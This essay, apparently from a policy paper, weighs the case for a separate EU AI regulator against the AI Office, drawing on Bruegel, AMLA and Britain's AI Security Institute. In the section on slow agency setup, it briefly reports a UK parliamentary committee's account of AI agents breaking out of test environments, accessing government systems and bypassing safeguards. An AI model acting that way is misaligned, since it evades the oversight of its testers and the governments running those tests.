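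An agency would probably be at least as accountable as the Commission for individual AI cases, because one person would have to explain them. But a chair who made poor decisions in good faith could stay until her term ended. The Commission has a better claim to shape general policy, since the Parliament approves its programme and can, in an extreme case, remove it. The Parliament and the Council have the best claim to set the risk limits.

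### Who should sit on the board?

A board of national representatives would give every elected government a voice. A country would find it harder to reject a decision as foreign interference if its own official had taken part. But the official might favour a local company, or trade a vote on AI for support on something else. Stix warns that participants with more resources can dominate a coordinating body's common position. On an AI board, the few countries with their own specialists could easily lead the rest.

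Majone argues that the consent of national governments is also not enough to make bodies above the member states legitimate, because those bodies exist partly to protect citizens' rights even when most governments would prefer otherwise.

Full-time independent members would know the subject better than national representatives and have fewer conflicting loyalties, but most voters would never have heard of them. A combination of the two, like AMLA's, would suit AI. National representatives could approve the budget, the work plan and the general testing methods, and a small full-time board could decide individual cases. The Parliament could also nominate a member or two with no background in the industry, to question what specialists consider settled.

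### Taking the blame

Politicians may like an agency because it lets them escape blame, which is a worse reason than credibility. Majone quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that legislators who delegate broadly "avoid or at best disguise their responsibility" for what follows. An AI law that required only "adequate" safety would suit such legislators. They could complain about bureaucrats if the agency blocked a popular model, or hold hearings if it allowed one that caused a disaster.

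Some insulation from voters may be useful, because an agency can take a necessary decision that would end a politician's career. It becomes a problem when legislators leave the agency to choose the acceptable level of risk and then deny any part in the choice. They will be tempted to do this because naming an acceptable chance of mass death is unpleasant.

The law could make it harder to shift blame onto the agency by requiring the Parliament and the Council to vote on the risk limits every two years. A power to overrule the agency would help too. If the Commission had 30 days to stop the release of Halden's model and did nothing, it could not later put all the blame on the agency.

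## What is lost when the regulator is separated from the rest of government?

An AI agency outside the European Commission would take years to set up, and it would find it harder to coordinate with other regulators and to get secret information. The Commission would also lose some of the people who know how its AI rules work in practice. Careful design could reduce most of these problems, but probably not the time it takes to set up the agency.

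An agency that is insulated from the rest of government can lose touch with people its staff need. If AI Office officials think a draft rule on chatbots is unworkable, they can tell the colleagues who are writing it. A separate agency might have to send the same warning by formal letter, and it might arrive after the Commission has published the rule.

### Isolated from whom?

Novelli and colleagues warn that a decentralised AI agency could become "somewhat isolated" from the other EU institutions, which would weaken its supervision and make a common European response harder. They mention, without giving examples, that the food and medicines agencies, their models for an AI agency, have isolation problems. They contrast these agencies with the AI Office, whose loosely defined mission could let it work across several areas.

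An agency might also isolate itself to reduce its workload. Novelli and colleagues imagine one that accepts responsibility only for "pure AI" and rejects any product that combines AI with something else. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software built on a model from Halden, the imaginary developer. The agency could leave the software to the medical regulator, which might assume the agency had already checked the model.

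Complete isolation is unlikely, however, because most agencies keep close ties with a "parent" department. An AI agency's parent would be DG CNECT, which also promotes AI, so the agency could hear every week from officials who want companies to adopt AI quickly and hardly ever from those who work on security or consumer protection. Its founding law should therefore give it regular contact with several departments.

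### Who would write the next set of rules?

In March 2026, Bruegel advised against an AI agency for two connected reasons. First, the rules were still changing. Legislators had added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act before all of it applied. Second, the Commission would lose expertise just when it needed to revise those rules. The AI Office helps write the Commission's proposals on AI, and Bruegel expects their quality to fall significantly without the Office's help.

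Bruegel points out that a separate agency may also have little influence over new laws, which can affect markets more than any case it brings. Bruegel recommends an agency for the Digital Services Act partly because it doesn't expect the duties in that law to change soon, and it accepts that an AI agency may become desirable once the AI rules are stable.

Bruegel's brief came out almost five months before the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. In one way the amendments strengthen its argument, since they confirm that the rules were unstable. More changes are likely, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and nobody has written the precise risk limits that an agency would need to comply with the Meroni doctrine. The people who write those limits should test some models first.

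In other ways the amendments weaken it. Having just revised the Act, legislators may leave it alone for a few years. The Omnibus also gave the Commission more power over AI companies, so political interference could now do more damage.

The case for waiting is probably a little stronger than it was in March, but only for the next few years. AI will keep changing, and if the EU waits until its AI rules are stable, it may wait forever. A better test is whether legislators have settled who sets the limits and who applies them. Once they have, the limits can change every year without changing the agency.

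Enforcers could also keep their influence on new rules after separation. Legislators could have an AI agency draft technical standards, as ESMA does, and require the Commission to publish the agency's opinion with every proposal on AI. The Commission would still need a few staff who could understand those opinions.

### Models inside platforms

A chatbot built into a social network falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and DG CNECT now handles both laws for the largest platforms. The social network X shows why having one department handle both could be useful. According to Bruegel, the risk assessment that X sent the Commission in August 2025 did not mention that people might use X's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors. Such images flooded the platform in January 2026. Someone who understood both image models and social networks might have noticed the omission.

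If an agency supervised Grok's model while the Commission supervised X, each might wait for the other to act. Both might also punish the company for the same conduct, a risk Bruegel raises about separating the Digital Markets Act from competition law. The Court of Justice allows two penalties under different laws, but only if the authorities coordinate and the total is not excessive.

However, a shared department did not prevent the Grok scandal. The Commission had X's assessment for more than four months before the images appeared. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models, but it shows that officials who share a department can miss things too.

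The AI Act and the Digital Services Act may also end up with separate regulators even if the AI Office stays in the Commission. If the EU followed Bruegel's advice and created an agency for the Digital Services Act, it would move platform regulation out of the Commission but leave AI regulation there.

Other overlaps between regulators already exist. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy, and no other European authority did the same. Novelli and colleagues also describe a healthcare AI system that the AI Office might welcome as an innovation but data protection regulators might oppose because of how it uses patients' records. They propose an AI Coordination Hub, where all the EU bodies concerned with AI would meet and make decisions together.

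A hub would help, but a duty to consult, with a deadline for replies, would help more. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining a data protection question must consult the responsible regulator, and can proceed alone if it gets no reply within a reasonable time. An AI agency and the Commission could follow a similar rule and form joint teams for companies like X.

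### A slow start

The European Commission proposed AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, in July 2021. AMLA legally came into being on 26 June 2024, and Bruegel reports that it should be fully operational about four years later, which would be about seven years after the proposal. If the Commission proposed an AI agency in August 2029, when its report on the need for one is due, and the process took as long, the agency would be fully operational in the summer of 2036.

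AI can change a great deal in much less time. The first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, answered questions in text and could not browse the web or run programs. Four years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AI agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A regulator designed around the first ChatGPT and opened four years later would have hired many people with the wrong skills.

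The EU could go faster. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months, and Bruegel thinks three years might be enough to set up an agency. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in August 2029 could be running in the spring of 2033. The Commission could also make its proposal before 2029, since the AI Act sets only a deadline for the report.

The Commission would keep its powers until the agency was ready, so AI would not go unsupervised. The greater danger is that supervision would get worse during the handover. The Commission would have little reason to fill posts it was about to lose, and good engineers might leave before learning who their next employer would be. Developers would notice and might delay answering the Commission until the new agency took over.

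### Pay and location

A separate agency would not automatically pay better than the Commission, because the EU's decentralised agencies use the same pay scales. An experienced specialist who joins at a middle grade starts on a basic salary of roughly €7,000 to €8,000 a month, plus allowances, and pays less tax than most people in Belgium. Many researchers at the leading AI companies earn several times as much.

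Separation could also leave the regulator with fewer experts. If the Commission kept 15 of the AI Office's 71 enforcement staff for an overlapping unit of the kind Novelli and colleagues suggest, the agency would start with about a fifth fewer enforcement staff than the Office has now.

An agency's location could do more harm than its pay. National governments compete to host EU agencies, and the winning city is not always one where the staff want to live. When the European Medicines Agency had to leave London because of Brexit, the final vote between Amsterdam and Milan was tied, and Amsterdam was chosen by drawing lots. In 2018 the agency said it expected to lose about 30 percent of its staff, and it cut back some of its work. The same loss would leave an AI agency of 71 people with about 50.

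Brussels is the obvious location for the agency because the AI Office's staff already live there. Governments might resist, because an agency brings jobs and prestige and Brussels already has plenty of both. The agency could also have a second office in a city with many AI researchers, such as Paris.

Legislators could fix the pay problem by allowing higher salaries for a few technical posts. Britain's AI Security Institute did something similar while it was part of a government department, adding a technical allowance to civil service pay and advertising research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. So a regulator can pay well without being independent if it has an exception to the pay rules, and the EU could make one for the AI Office too.

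### Secret information

To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and which mistakes usually stop people. Governments keep much of this secret, for good reason. Tests of hacking ability raise a similar problem, because intelligence services know about attacks and software flaws that are not public. A regulator without access to this knowledge might approve a model after it failed an easy task, without testing it on the tasks that matter.

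The Commission has secure rooms, staff with security clearance, and rules for handling classified documents. A new agency would need all of these, along with agreements to exchange documents. Intelligence services normally control who else may see what they share, so the Commission could not automatically pass their documents to the agency.

But the Commission's advantage is smaller than it looks. The EU Treaties leave national security to each member state, and the EU's own intelligence centre depends mainly on what national services choose to share. French or German intelligence services would have to trust a regulator's staff before telling them anything sensitive, whether those staff worked at the AI Office or at an agency.

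Independent regulators can earn enough trust to be given access to secrets. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is a public body outside the ministries, and its inspectors need such access to regulate security at civil nuclear sites and safety at the sites where Britain makes its nuclear weapons.

For the most sensitive tests, a national laboratory could run the model itself and give the agency only the result. This would be quick to arrange, but the agency would have to rely on a test it could not check, and its decisions would be harder to defend in court. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the Court of Justice accepted that authorities may have to withhold some evidence from the person affected, but it required them to give enough reasons for that person to respond and for judges to check the decision. If the agency withdrew Halden's model because of a secret test,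 it would have to tell Halden roughly what the model had done.

### Britain's institute inside the government

Britain instead founded the AI Security Institute inside its technology department in 2023, and the Institute became one of the world's most respected groups for testing AI models. Without any legal power over the companies, it has tested leading American models before their release and worked with British agencies that specialise in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

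In February 2025, a minister told MPs that the work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading developers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When asked later that year whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

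Being inside the government clearly helped the Institute get secret information. It is harder to say whether it also helped get companies to cooperate. Developers may have cooperated because the Institute could not punish them. If the Institute's testers find a dangerous flaw, the company may be embarrassed but won't be fined, so its engineers can speak fairly freely. If the Institute could fine developers, their lawyers would probably want to review every answer first.

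The disadvantage of voluntary cooperation is that a company can refuse. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that it does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right of access to models and no power to stop a release.

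#### When the department disappears

A regulator inside a department also depends on the department's survival. In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and spread responsibility for technology policy across the government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

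The Institute seems to have remained close to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The prime minister's advisers can therefore hear about a worrying test result directly from someone at the Institute. An independent regulator could not easily share a senior official with the government. But it would probably have kept its own staff, budget and legal duties while ministers reorganised the departments around it.

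#### What the human rights committee asked for

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates their work. The report's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for a single independent statutory body to monitor risks, receive complaints, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish companies that break the rules.

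The regulator would also be able to take AI systems off the market, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Some high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could sell or use them. The committee proposes banning a few uses of AI, along with the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, such as those able to escape human control. If the regulator decided which systems the ban covered, officials whom ministers could not direct would hold a great deal of power.

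The two parliamentary committees seem to disagree about how much an independent body should decide. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, wants the regulator to "set policy" as well as enforce it. The business committee argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The business committee's view fits better with the usual case for independent agencies, in which politicians choose the limits and the agency applies them.

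Computer Weekly reports that existing regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator" for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They had their own powers to protect, but their objection has merit, since a bank regulator knows more about lending than an AI regulator would. The same article quotes Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, who said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Her comparison is a good argument for a specialised body, but it doesn't show that the body has to be independent, because Britain's medicines regulator is an executive agency of the health department.

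#### The government's response

The government had two months to answer the human rights committee, but by late November the deadline had passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Nine days after the committee reported, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the chair of the business committee about AI regulation more generally. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither commits it to a new regulator nor rules one out (Narayan, 2026).

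In July 2024 the British government told Parliament that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. It also promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing, as Radmore reports in *Government responds on governance of AI*. By September 2026 it had done neither. The Institute's technical excellence may have made delay easier, because ministers could point to its work when asked what they were doing about AI safety.

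### Designs in between

#### Spinning off the existing office

The EU could build an agency out of the AI Office instead of creating one from nothing. Bruegel notes that the European Chemicals Agency began this way, with experts from the Commission's research centre who moved to Finland. The Commission's financial services department is preparing AMLA, including its offices and first recruits.

For AI, the two enforcement units could move together and keep working on their open cases. The agency would then have experienced staff from its first day and avoid much of the slow start. It would also inherit the Office's habits, as America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its predecessor's.

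The law should fix the date when the agency takes over each power. Otherwise, the Commission could keep finding reasons why the agency was not ready. The agency could start with new cases while the Commission finished the old ones, so that no developer had to explain itself twice.

#### Separating the scientists from the enforcers

Governments could also separate testing from enforcement. Novelli and colleagues suggest learning from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets criteria for judging evidence about medical treatments and commissions reviews from independent researchers. An AI evaluator could similarly set the tests, run some itself, pay outside laboratories to run others, and publish the results for the enforcer to act on.

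The EU could make the scientists independent and keep the enforcers inside the Commission, as it does for food safety. Politicians could then ignore a bad test result but could not easily change it. This arrangement would also raise few problems under the Meroni doctrine, because the scientists would not make binding decisions.

Britain could do the opposite, leaving the AI Security Institute inside the government and creating an independent regulator to act on its findings. The scientists would stay close to the intelligence services, and ministers could not stop a case. But ministers might be able to delay the tests a case depended on. To prevent this, the regulator should have the right to order a test and receive the full result.

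Independent enforcers matter more where the main fear is that politicians will protect a company, but a country that relies heavily on secret knowledge for its tests has a good reason to keep the scientists inside the government. In either case, the scientists would need a legal right of access to models, which the AI Security Institute still lacks.

#### A protected office inside the Commission

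The quickest option is to leave the AI Office inside the Commission and give it more protection. The Commission already has a model for this in OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. OLAF is part of the Commission, but its director-general serves a single seven-year term and may not take instructions on investigations. The director-general can sue the Commission if it threatens that independence.

An AI Office with the same protection could also have its own line in the EU budget, so that DG CNECT could not move the Office's money to other projects. It could publish every decision, including decisions to drop a serious case. Officials would remain close to the people who write the rules and supervise the platforms, and would not have to relocate.

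The Commission could make many of these changes by amending its 2024 decision creating the Office, perhaps within months. But a later Commission could reverse them just as quickly, so the Parliament and the Council would do better to write them into the AI Act.

The main weakness of OLAF as a model is that it investigates and makes recommendations but does not fine companies. The commissioners would still vote on a large fine for Halden. The Office could publish its recommended fine before the vote, so that the commissioners would have to explain any reduction, but this would be a weaker safeguard than letting an agency decide for itself. Having the Office would make a later move to a separate agency easier, because it would already have its own director, budget and published record of cases.
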